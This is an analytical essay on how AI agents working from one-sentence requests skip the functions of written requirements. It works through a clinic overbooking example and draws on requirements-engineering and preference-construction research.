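# What is lost when AI agents act without written requirements

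## What a written requirement does, and what an agent does without one

People and organizations usually write down what they want before handing work to someone else. A company that orders software writes a specification. A city that needs a bridge publishes a request for proposals, which describes the need and invites suppliers to bid. The writing takes time, and people often treat it as a bureaucratic chore, as Nuseibeh and Easterbrook noted in *Requirements Engineering* (2000), a survey of the field that studies such documents.

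AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, let people skip writing requirements and start with a single sentence. OpenAI tells ordinary users that a short prompt often works and that context and boundaries are optional, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. For developers, OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* recommends instructing its GPT-6.2 model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and carry on. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while it continues with work that does not depend on the answer. Either way, the agent supplies most of what the request left out. How much is lost depends on what purpose the written requirements would have served.

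### Terms

The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent can have more than one principal. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* counts Anthropic, the businesses that build on its Claude models, and the end users as principals. A single principal may also be an organization whose people want different things.

A requirement is a statement of what a result must do or be for the principal to want it. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018) defines it similarly, as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". A specification is a written set of requirements precise enough to build from and check against. An acceptance criterion is a stated condition that the principal uses to decide whether to accept the delivered work.

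An agent can find out what a principal wants through elicitation or inference. Elicitation means asking, showing examples or explaining options. Inference means estimating what the principal wants from behavior, records or context, without asking. Both matter most when a request is underspecified, meaning that several materially different results would satisfy it.

### Five functions of the document

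A requirements document can do at least five things for a principal.

1. It informs whoever does the work. This is the function everyone thinks of, and the only one that faces outward, toward the supplier.
2. It shows the principal what they had not considered. IEEE (1998), the engineers' professional body, advised in a recommended practice for software specifications that careful review can expose omissions and inconsistencies while they are still easy to correct.
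3. It settles disagreement among several people. IEEE expected the drafting to force the various groups inside the customer's organization to consider all the requirements before design begins. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook go further and call explicit description a precondition for resolving conflicts between the people with a stake in a system.
4. It fixes a yardstick before results arrive. IEEE describes a baseline, part of the contract, against which the customer can measure compliance. The timing matters, because someone who has already seen the result can pick whichever standard it happens to meet.
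5. It leaves a record. People who inherit the work can trace a requirement back to its origin and find out why it is there, which they need to know before they change it.

IEEE's list describes what experienced engineers expected from a good specification but includes no measurements, and a long document does not guarantee any of the five. The London Stock Exchange canceled Taurus, its automated settlement system, in March 1993 after more than six years of development. The exchange had spent $130 million and securities firms another $600 million. Bergman, King and Lyytinen, in *Large-Scale Requirements Analysis Revisited* (2002), point out that the project followed established methods and had detailed documentation. Its backers had still not agreed whom the system should serve, or how.

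### Two views of what the writing does

On the transmission view, a written requirement conveys a want that already exists. Bergman and colleagues trace the traditional form of this view to two assumptions, that requirements are "out there" in the minds of the people concerned, where an analyst can collect them, and that those people broadly agree about the organization's goals. If both hold, the document serves only to inform, because the principal has nothing to discover and no disagreement to settle. The principal can check the finished work against the want itself, which has not changed, so a written standard adds little, and a written record only repeats what the principal could restate on request. An agent that infers the want correctly therefore makes the document unnecessary and saves weeks of drafting.

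The construction view holds that people partly form or settle what they want as they state it. Specialists tend to choose words that fit this view. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook explain that "elicitation" replaced "capture" because the older word suggested that requirements already existed and could be collected by asking the right question. Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, say the process includes discovery, emergence and development. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard doesn't fit neatly with either view. Its definition of a requirement assumes a need that already exists and can be translated, while its note on requirements engineering lists "discovering" and "developing" among the tasks.

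The two views differ on whether the principal already has a complete preference for the agent to infer. If they do, better inference gets the agent closer to it. But if the principal has never weighed one thing against another, they have no preference between them yet, so reading more records won't reveal one. A defender of the transmission view could fairly reply that the agent could predict what the principal would have settled on after a proper discussion, and deliver that. But where several people are involved, the outcome may depend on who takes part and who gives way, and even an accurate prediction would bind them to a compromise that none of them had made.

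### A clinic with forty slots

Suppose a clinic has 40 appointment slots a day, one patient to a slot, and patients miss 20% of their appointments. That rate is within the usual range of 15% to 30% cited in *Agile Six Sigma in Healthcare*, a case study of a children's hospital. The manager tells an agent to "keep the slots full". The agent looks up the attendance figures and books 48 patients, 20% more than there are slots.

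On average 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 of them arrive, comfortably under 40. The average conceals the spread. If each patient decides independently, the number of arrivals X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of more arrivals than slots is the sum of the chances of 41, 42 and so on up to 48:

P(X > 40) = Σ C(48, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(48−k), for k = 41 to 48

= 0.100 + 0.067 + 0.037 + 0.017 + 0.006 + 0.002 (for 46 to 48 together) = 0.229

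So on slightly more than one day in five, the clinic has more patients than slots. The manager's sentence would also have fitted other policies, such as taking 40 bookings, which would assign a patient to every slot, or taking 50, which would bring in 40 patients on an average day.

| Bookings a day | Expected arrivals | Chance that more than 40 arrive | Such days in a 250-day year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
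| 40 | 32.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 45 | 36.0 | 3.8% | 10 |
| 48 | 38.4 | 22.9% | 57 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 44.4% | 111 |

The daily total also understates the waiting. Suppose the agent fits in the extra eight patients by double-booking eight slots. The probability that both patients turn up for a given slot is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance that this happens in at least one of the eight slots on a given day is 1 − 0.36^8, or more than 99.9%. Somebody waits almost every day, including days when only 35 people come.

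The agent's idea was reasonable. *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* (Parente, Salvatore and colleagues, 2018) compared 112 days of overbooking in a magnetic resonance ward with 62 days without it. Hourly revenue rose by 15.4%. Average waits grew by about six minutes and staff overtime by ten, but neither increase was statistically significant. This is decent evidence for careful overbooking. The ward had five scanners and a statistical model of how likely each patient was to miss the appointment, and it deliberately used a low estimate of that likelihood. Overbooking by a flat 20% has none of these safeguards.

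If someone at the clinic had tried to write an acceptance criterion such as "no patient waits longer than __ minutes," they would have needed a number for the blank. Nursing would have proposed a low one, since nurses face the crowded waiting room and stay late. Finance would have asked how many bookings the clinic would lose by meeting it. In the table, going from 45 bookings to 48 adds 2.4 visits a day and nearly fifty overfull days a year. The two departments disagree about whether that is a good trade, but neither had said so because nobody had asked them for a number.

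Of the functions a written requirement serves, informing was the smallest loss to the clinic. The agent did not know what "full" meant or when the nurses' shift ended, but an agent that guessed better could have inferred much of this from overtime sheets and complaints. There is a good case for the transmission view on this function.

The manager also missed a chance to notice that the request left out waiting time and which patients would get the double-booked slots. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) describes American scheduling software that predicts who will miss an appointment and gives the least reliable patients the slots with the longest waits. Because the attendance records correlate with race, Black patients wait longer. When researchers changed the objective to minimize waits for the group expected to wait longest, the gap became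 statistically insignificant and schedule quality fell by only about 1%. A clinic that cared about equal waits could have had them with little loss of schedule quality, but the stated goal was efficiency and nobody had written down equal waits as another.

With no written requirement to settle the dispute between finance and nursing, the agent decided it largely in finance's favor, and neither side knew there had been a decision. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue in *The Specification Paradox* that language models do not negotiate requirements or resolve conflicting intentions by themselves, and that ambiguity turns into executable behavior. They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they give too little credit to agents that can now stop to ask. Still, a question to the manager would have reached only one person, and the conflict was between two departments. Slower work used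 to expose such problems by accident. In software teams, according to an opinion article published by O'Reilly, a reviewer or tester would stumble on the missing case. A receptionist given the manager's sentence might have tried 42 bookings, heard about it from the nurses by Thursday and taken the complaint to management.

A month later the manager wants to know whether the scheme worked. Finance points to a fifth more visits than before, and nursing to the four or five days when the clinic overflowed. The month would count as a failure under a limit of one overfull day in twenty and as a success under a target of 38 visits a day, but neither was agreed beforehand, so each department judges by the figure it likes. Parente and colleagues could report a trade-off because they tracked revenue, waits, idle time and overtime together.

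Finally, without a written requirement, whoever inherits the schedule has no record of why it has 48 bookings. The agent's log may show that it assumed 20% missed appointments, but it cannot show what the clinic was willing to accept, because the clinic never said. If text-message reminders later cut missed appointments to 15%, the same 48 bookings would bring in 40.8 patients on average and exceed the clinic's capacity on 57% of days.

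### Three cases

How much of this a principal keeps depends on whether there is a document and on who wrote it.

In the first case there is no document. The principal types a request and the agent acts. A prompt may contain requirements, but *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (2026) describes prompts as often ad hoc and without the structure of formal requirements. A prompt of any length is a specification if it is precise enough to build from and check against. People can also discover requirements without a document, by learning from mistakes what they wanted. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports that programmers frequently have to add tacit knowledge to their prompts after seeing output they did not intend. Such a mistake is easy to correct in a paragraph of text, but harder to correct once 48 people have taken the morning off work.

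In the second case the agent drafts the document, as often happens in spec-driven development, a fast-spreading practice in which a specification is written before the agent's code. The draft can be short. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, had a model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. An existing agent built the program from it, and that program then built a second version of itself from the same text. The specification gave both agents enough information for that task. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found that having a model write a requirements document before coding improves the result even when no developer is available to answer questions. The principal was absent, so that gain cannot come from the principal learning anything. At the clinic, an agent-drafted page would supply a record and some standard for judging the work. Whether it also brought out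 the quarrel over waiting would depend on who read it and whether they treated it as a draft needing review and approval, as *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends for AI-generated requirements.

In the third case, the principal writes the document and the agent works from it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) quotes developers who describe doing this. One gives the agent thorough requirements and context before each task, then tells it to ask about anything unclear. These developers had already found that agents follow plans well, so their accounts illustrate the practice but don't measure its benefit.

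The second and third cases overlap, since people edit agents' drafts and agents tidy people's notes. They differ in who made the choices. If the clinic's agent proposes 48 and a nurse changes it to 45, the clinic chose the number, even though the agent drafted the page.

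## The theoretical case that organizations settle their wants by drafting

The transmission view is still the textbook one in software. *HiddenLens* (2026), which presents an AI tool for finding hidden assumptions in requirements, places all collection of requirements and agreement on them before any programming. People have objected to that order for more than forty years. Some were software engineers whose customers could not state their requirements in advance, and others were organization theorists who doubted that organizations have settled goals to state. Both groups argued mostly from experience and observation. Several of them also recommended trying things out rather than writing things down, so they support the construction view of wants more firmly than they support drafting.

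### Customers who cannot say what they want

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided building software into essential and accidental tasks. The essential task is to work out the interlocking concepts that make up a program. The accidental tasks are to express those concepts in a programming language and make them run on a machine. If accidental tasks take a fraction *a* of the effort, a tool that eliminates them speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain needs *a* = 0.9. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. In that case, even a perfect tool for expressing programs would less than double the speed.

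Brooks considered deciding precisely what to build the hardest part of the conceptual work and the hardest to fix later. Clients usually don't know which questions need answers, and they have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. Even "make it work like our old paper system" is too simple an instruction, because nobody wants exactly that. Brooks concluded that a client cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He blamed many failed purchases on buyers who assume they can specify a system, collect bids and have it built.

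Brooks's statement that "the client does not know what he wants" could mean that the client has a settled want but lacks the words for it, or that he has never faced the question and so has no answer yet. Brooks's remark about unconsidered detail suggests he mostly meant the second, but he never separated the two. His remedy, which works for both, was to build rapid prototypes, quick versions with the main functions in place, and then grow the software one function at a time. In this account, wants take shape while people try things, and the document matters much less.

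Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence because he thought the hard part of building software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". When he calculated how much a tool could speed up the work, he assumed that people would still do the deciding. An agent that starts from one sentence also makes decisions, so it can exceed the limit he calculated. The client gets the software sooner, but the agent has answered questions that the client never saw.

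Swartout and Balzer argued more narrowly in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that the limits of the available technology can force a change in the specification, and that choices made during building can suggest additions to it. Suppose the clinic wants its booking system to use a separate risk of absence for each patient, but the software can store only one rate. The clinic then has to change its requirement, though it may still want exactly what it wanted before, so this case is consistent with the transmission view. Now suppose the builder finds a text-reminder feature in the software and the clinic decides it wants reminders. That looks more like a new want, though a defender of the transmission view would answer that the clinic always wanted fewer missed appointments and has merely learned of a way to get them.

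Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that writing a specification first and making a prototype first both produced good software, though the methods are opposites. With either method, somebody thinks carefully about the problem for the second time during the final build, and they proposed that this might matter more than anything else about the methods. They were practitioners and offered no measurements. If they were right, a principal who sends an agent a sentence loses the first careful pass, and will not have thought carefully about the problem even if the agent does so twice.

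### A tidy document from an untidy process

The best argument for writing a requirements document comes from the engineers Parnas and Clements, who doubted that anyone had ever built a system by the ideal process of deriving it step by step from its requirements. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), they gave seven reasons why no team works this way. The people who commission a system usually don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the developers all they know. Facts discovered during building invalidate earlier choices, people can't keep every detail in mind, and circumstances change. Parnas and Clements advised teams to fake the ideal process by producing the documents it would have produced, just as mathematicians publish a polished proof and leave out the messy way they found it.

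Some of Parnas and Clements's reasons for having a requirements document are familiar, such as insurance against staff turnover and a basis for tests. They also warned that without one, programmers make requirements decisions by accident while they design, often without knowing the application, and different people ask the same question and get inconsistent answers. They wanted the document to cover what a system should do when it cannot meet its full requirements, which most documents ignored. For the clinic, that would have meant a rule for the day when 43 patients turn up for 40 slots.

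Parnas and Clements also expected the document to settle arguments among programmers. A dispute between finance and nursing is different, because the departments must reach some agreement before the document can record it. Parnas and Clements thought users were rarely equipped to write the document, so developers should draft it and users should review and approve it.

An agent can write a rational-looking history for anything, but that isn't enough to satisfy two of the rules that Parnas and Clements followed. They treated no design decision as made until it was in the documents, so writing it down was part of deciding. They also recorded each alternative they had considered and why they rejected it. Their faking tidied up the order of real decisions. If an agent invents reasons afterward for a number that nobody weighed, the document may look identical, but the clinic still hasn't decided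 anything. Another of their rules suits agents well. Where information is missing, the writer marks the gap and designs on the assumption that the answer may change. An agent following that rule could have written "Maximum wait: not decided", which would have been useful to the clinic's manager.

Their evidence is a single case, a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years later, testers still chose their tests from it and engineers still used it to describe changes. Parnas had helped write the document, and there was no comparison project. The case shows that such a document can last as a record and a basis for testing, but it is little evidence of whether writing the document changed what anyone wanted.

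Recent writers have tried to combine written requirements with trial and error. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) calls a complete set of requirements an illusion and treats requirements work as a process of education, but insists that people can and must engineer requirements. Brooker, in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (2026), argues that teams discover requirements as they go and should revise the specification each time, with agents updating the code and humans resolving conflicts among requirements. Brooker, who works for Amazon Web Services and has written for the blog of Kiro, a tool for this way of working, reports large gains in speed but gives no figures. The proposal is sensible on its own terms, but it depends on people reading each revision closely enough to notice a conflict.

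### Organizations that learn what they want by acting

Software engineers usually pictured a single client who was unsure what they wanted. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) instead describes organizations, especially universities, whose goals are inconsistent and ill-defined. Their members don't fully understand how the organization works and take part in its decisions only some of the time. Such an organization "discovers preferences through action more than it acts on the basis of preferences".

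The garbage can is any occasion that calls for a decision, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they have. They often have the solution before the problem, and Cohen and colleagues describe a computer as an answer looking for a question. Drafting requirements is such an occasion. At the clinic, people drafting a page about booking rules might bring in the nurses' grievance over unpaid overtime and somebody's long-standing wish for new scheduling software.

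They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers over twenty time periods. Each problem attaches to one choice at a time and moves to whichever seems closest to completion. Decision makers also put their energy into the choice closest to completion. A choice goes through once the energy spent on it covers the needs of all the problems attached to it. This can happen by resolution, when the decision makers deal with the problems; by oversight, when they decide before any problem has attached; or by flight, when the problems move to another choice and leave nothing in the way.

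Across 324 runs, the average organization made 9.0 of its 10 choices but left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. A shortage of energy does not explain this. Under the lightest workload, the organization had 66 units of energy and its problems needed only 22, yet 45% of its completed choices were made by flight or oversight.

A signed requirements document can therefore leave a dispute unresolved. If the deadline comes before the nurses have joined in, or if the quarrel over waiting moves to the annual staffing review, the clinic will approve the document without settling the quarrel. The London Stock Exchange's Taurus project looks similar, since it had detailed documents but its backers still disagreed. In the simulation, however, 58% of completed choices resolved problems when each problem could attach to only one choice, against 26% when any problem could attach to any choice, though decisions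 generally took longer under the restriction. By a loose analogy, a form that requires drafters to state the longest acceptable wait makes that dispute harder to avoid.

The simulation includes problems, choices and energy but no preferences that could change, so it offers no evidence about how preferences form. Cohen and colleagues assumed that organizations discover preferences by acting. They took this premise from earlier studies of universities and applied it to part of what any organization does.

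The premise also supports acting first at least as well as writing first. Drafting a page is an action, and so is taking 48 bookings a day for a week. A clinic that tried this and then argued about the crowded waiting room would also discover its preferences, with better information than a meeting could provide. March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, describes rational choice as two guesses, one about future consequences and one about what the chooser will prefer when those consequences arrive. Someone who writes down a maximum wait before the scheme starts has to make both guesses, while waiting a week would let them replace much of the guessing with experience. The paper opens with a student asking March whether formal decision procedures might make actual decisions worse, a question he took seriously. According to a summary of *The Technology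 of Foolishness*, March listed the belief that purposes exist before action among society's articles of faith.

So March's argument partly supports a manager who types one sentence and waits to see what happens. But in the garbage can model, the learning happens among the people who take part, whom Cohen and colleagues describe as working out what they are doing while they do it. When an agent does the booking, staff see the crowded room but not the choices that led to it, and they may blame the weather or the bus timetable. Acting first is also better suited to work that people can undo, such as a draft letter or a test version of a program, than to a schedule that keeps real patients waiting.

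### Requirements that record no need

Even if people settle things by drafting, they may settle the wrong things. Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, reports seeing at least three software projects that produced no meaningful requirements. The teams had labelled goals, design decisions or wish-list items as requirements.

Ralph defines a requirement as a feature that a product must have to achieve a goal. Suppose that *n* designs would achieve goal *g*, and write F₁ for the set of features of the first design, F₂ for the second, and so on. The requirements are the features that all the designs share:

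R_g = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

Suppose the clinic decides that patients may outnumber slots on no more than one day in twenty. At least three policies would achieve that.

| Policy | Missed appointments | Bookings | Slots | Chance of more patients than slots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take fewer bookings | 20% | 45 | 40 | 3.8% |
| Send text reminders | 15% | 43 | 40 | 3.4% |
| Add three slots | 20% | 48 | 43 | 2.5% |

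The policies have no booking figure in common, only one involves reminders and only one adds slots. "Book 45 patients" is therefore a design decision, even if a nurse and an accountant argued for a week to arrive at it. Ralph adds that nobody can be sure the list of designs is complete. He imagines a company that writes a detailed specification for an antivirus system, until a reviewer asks why it doesn't just switch to Mac or Linux computers. All the supposed requirements turn out to be features of one solution. (It is worth noticing that the question came up because there was a draft to review.)

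Ralph worries that the word "requirement" discourages people from looking for alternatives. He draws on psychological research on anchoring and fixation but does not test the effect himself. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) goes further and argues that most so-called requirements are design decisions. It suggests that the belief in requirements persists partly because managers want to outsource work and sign enforceable contracts.

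Ralph acknowledges that his definition has limits. Features can raise the chance of success without being strictly necessary. A reliable remark that the board will reject anything that doesn't run on an iPhone can justify a requirement without a survey of every design. The definition also leaves out preferences that aren't essential to the goal. That is a serious omission for a principal, since a clinic can want short waits even if it could manage without them. Ralph argues that calling some requirements optional would add to the confusion. He also rejects requirements that hold only once a design has been chosen, because almost any design decision could then count as one.

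Ralph's argument weakens the transmission view more than the construction view. If a statement records a decision that the drafters made, it doesn't transmit a need that existed earlier. Ralph also takes the goal as given, while much of the dispute between the two views is about where goals come from. For the construction view, his argument is a warning about the quality of what gets drafted. The clinic might settle on 45 bookings after debate and then turn down text reminders because 45 had become "the requirement". Parnas and Clements had guarded against this with a rule that every statement in the document should hold for all acceptable products, but Ralph shows how hard that rule is to follow.

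### Agreements that depend on vagueness

Another objection is that drafting can start a fight that an organization was managing to avoid. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, describes a theory that Cyert and March published in 1963. In this theory, organizations never fully resolve the conflicts among their goals but reach a "quasi-resolution." They let departments pursue their own goals, attend to one goal at a time, and keep spare resources, or slack, so that the goals collide less often. According to the review, conflict persists partly because nobody can write a complete contract. The clinic had avoided conflict through slack. With 40 bookings a day, eight slots stood empty on average, so the nurses never had to ask for a limit on waiting.

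Eisenberg argued for vague language in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) because people in organizations have several goals, which often conflict, and clarity does not always serve them best. Ambiguous wording lets people with different aims unite behind the same phrase, an effect he called unified diversity. It also makes change easier and preserves privileged positions.

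Preserving privileged positions mainly benefits those who hold them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarizes Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company, which questioned whether employees given ambiguous instructions by management could express their opinions freely. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe one body of research that treats ambiguity as an obstacle to collective action and another that treats it as a resource. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) found both effects in a single cooperative. Vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and brought on a crisis, while vague bylaws let the members reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent. This is only one case, but it suggests being precise about who does what and leaving broad purposes loose. Vagueness can also be accidental, in which case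 people haven't agreed to differ. *HiddenLens* points out that people who read a vague word differently may not share an understanding even though nobody is exactly wrong.

Eisenberg's argument is a good reason not to make finance and nursing rank all their goals on paper. It gives much less support to skipping the document and handing the job to an agent. "Keep the slots full" could prevent conflict among human staff because each could interpret it in their own way and ease off when a colleague complained. An agent has to pick a number of bookings. As Banfield wrote in *Ends and Means in Planning*, a vague end may need restating in specific terms before it can guide a choice. When the agent does the restating, the clinic gets the precision it had avoided, applied every day, without the argument that might have produced a better number. The clinic also loses slack, because moving from 40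 bookings to 48 fills 6.4 of the eight slots that usually stood empty, and those empty slots had been preventing conflict between the two departments.

The clinic could give the agent what it needs by agreeing on a booking limit for one month, while leaving open whether revenue matters more than comfort.

### What the construction view predicts

Changes to requirements during a project are weak evidence for the construction view, though people often cite them. The transmission view can also explain them, since the customer may have misspoken or forgotten something, or the market may have changed. To tell the views apart, researchers need cases where the two views predict different results.

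Laboratory research on constructed preferences tests whether individuals already have a want or form it while answering questions about it. Researchers ask a person the same question in different ways. If the want already exists, careful questioning should bring the answers together, whereas if the person forms it while answering, the wording and order of the questions should have a lasting effect.

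On both views, an agent with more records should guess better about familiar choices. But only the construction view predicts that the agent will keep making errors on trade-offs the principal has never faced, such as the clinic's trade-off between extra visits and longer waits.

For groups, the transmission view predicts that someone who interviewed each member beforehand could forecast the agreed document, apart from the outcome of open bargaining. The construction view predicts that the document will contain positions nobody held at the start, and that different people, or the same people meeting in a different order, would have agreed on something else.

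The cleanest test would hold the text constant and vary who wrote it. Two principals would give the same specification to the same builder, but one would have worked it out and the other would have received it from an agent and signed it. If a requirement only communicates what a principal already wants, both should get equally good results and judge them by the same standard. If drafting also shapes what a principal wants, the principal who only signed should discover more unwelcome consequences after delivery and change more of the document.

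None of these tests would show that the writing itself matters. To show that, researchers would have to compare people who spend an afternoon drafting with people who spend it trying out rough versions. Berry and Wing's proposal implies that the two groups would do about equally well, and Brooks would presumably have expected the second group to do better. If they are right, a principal can skip the document without losing much understanding of their own, as long as they try several versions before the agent does anything that cannot be undone.

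## Psychological experiments on stating what one wants

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people express the same wants when asked in a different way, mostly with gambles, small purchases and students' career plans. Participants often gave different answers to logically equivalent questions. In a smaller set of experiments that more closely resemble requirements work, participants wrote down their aims, criteria or reasons, and researchers studied the benefits and harms of doing so.

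### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of gambles. In one pair, a safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot pays $3.94. Participants first chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each gamble on its own. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should also price it higher than the long shot.

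In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates imagined that they owned each gamble and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The table shows their answers for the six pairs of gambles, as shares of all answers.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. The opposite reversal was rare. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), so they weren't indifferent between the gambles.

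Careless answers would also produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out whether carelessness could explain them all. Suppose that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and that students sometimes report the wrong gamble by mistake, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Call the cells in the top row of the table *a* and *b*, and those in the bottom row *c* and *d*. Whatever the error rates, it follows that

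p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. The figures in the table give 0.0258 / 0.088 = 0.29, which is above that limit. Two further experiments also give values above 0.25, so a single preference with random mistakes does not fit the data.

In the second experiment, 66 students stated the most they would pay for a gamble instead of the least they would sell it for, a small change to the question. Reversals after choosing the safe bet fell to 51%. Sellers in the first experiment had priced the long shots $3.56 above their average worth, while buyers priced theirs 4 cents below it. The gambles also differed between the two experiments, but Lichtenstein and Slovic had expected buyers to bid lower than sellers.

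The third experiment had only 14 participants but was much more careful. The participants played the gambles for money, practiced at length, made each judgment three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. They still reversed after 56% of their safe choices. Eleven of them were then interviewed by an experimenter who tried to persuade them to stop reversing. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and two never changed any. The other three changed only after the experimenter showed how to exploit them. The experimenter could sell them the long shot at the high price they had set, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy the safe bet back at the lower price they had set, and start again.

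Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that pricing and choosing are different mental tasks. Someone who sets a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts it downward, usually too little. Someone who chooses between two gambles has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same finding among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, both for gambles that gain money on average and for gambles that lose it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the psychologists' methods, but they found the same reversals when they ran their own version in 1979.

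The clinic's manager could be inconsistent in the same way. Offered a calm schedule and a crowded one side by side, the manager might choose the calm one. Asked what each schedule is worth in dollars a month, the same manager might put the higher figure on the crowded one, because visits are easier to convert into dollars than waiting is. An agent that had heard only one of these answers would take it as what the manager wants. The gambles support this only to a limited extent, though, because Lichtenstein and Slovic made each pair nearly equal in value. Small influences can change the answer when options are that close, and many real choices are not.

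### Prices built on arbitrary digits

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random draw could turn an answer into a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness because people valued the products sensibly relative to one another, even though the overall level of their valuations was arbitrary.

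A student might not know what owning a keyboard is like, but participants in the next experiments put a value on something they had just experienced in full, usually a screeching noise played over headphones. They first considered a hypothetical offer containing an arbitrary number, then gave their own terms.

| Participants | What they stated | Arbitrary number | Average answer after a low number | Average answer after a high number |
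| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 | Payment required for 10 to 60 seconds of noise | 10¢ or 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| 90 | Payment required for 100 to 600 seconds of noise | Three social security digits, read as dollars and cents | $3.55 | $5.76 |
| 53, bidding in groups | Payment required for 30 seconds of noise | 10¢ or $1 | 38¢ | $1.32 |
| 59 | Longest noise they would bear to avoid a foul drink | One minute or three minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

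The last row matters because it involves no money. People had no fixed rate for trading one unpleasant thing against another, even though they had sampled both minutes earlier.

Another experiment gave 44 students three arbitrary numbers in turn, each with a different noise. Half saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and half saw them in reverse. The first number had the most lasting influence. By the third noise everyone had seen all three numbers, but those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45.

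The arbitrary numbers affected prices more than comparisons. When the 90 students in the second row ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had spoiled, their digits had no detectable effect on the ranking. Nor did the numbers clearly affect whether the 44 students preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. Each comparison was an extra task at the end of an experiment and could have missed a modest effect. Still, the transmission view may be more accurate about which of two things people like better than about how much of one they would give up for the other.

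These effects are also less dependable than the original figures suggest. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used the same kind of manipulation and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles.

Requirements contain many quantities of the kind these experiments put in doubt. Everyone at the clinic can say that short waits are better than long ones, but the acceptance criterion "no patient waits longer than __ minutes" needs a number. If somebody opens the meeting by suggesting thirty, the discussion may stay close to thirty.

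People may not always know whether they want more or less of something. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports three studies in which some participants had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad.

### Formed or discovered

Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) describes two extreme assumptions behind research on what people want. One is that people already have an answer to nearly any question, and the researcher's job is to ask it without bias. The other is that people hold only a few basic values and have to work out an answer to anything unfamiliar. Under the first assumption, researchers should avoid making suggestions because these would distort the answer. Under the second, researchers who avoid all suggestions may leave people without the help they need to work out an answer, and then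 record the first thing they say.

*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) takes a position close to Fischhoff's second assumption. It argues that people have limited capacity for handling information and often lack well-defined preferences, so they build them as needed, using strategies that depend on the task. For example, a person who expects to defend a choice to a boss may give weight to whatever is easy to justify. The paper allows that people can have settled preferences about familiar things. This is the most plausible form of the construction view, and it suggests that a principal is more likely to have a preference for an agent to infer when booking a hotel for the hundredth time than when setting an overbooking policy for the first time.

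In the 1990s, Plott proposed a rival explanation, the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a real stake in the outcome to discover them. Early answers are impulsive and noisy, so the experiments above may have tested people before they had learned what they wanted. The hypothesis is close to the transmission view, but it adds that people may not have access to what they want at the start. Unlike the construction view, it predicts that as people gain experience, arbitrary features should influence their answers less and the answers should move toward what they wanted all along.

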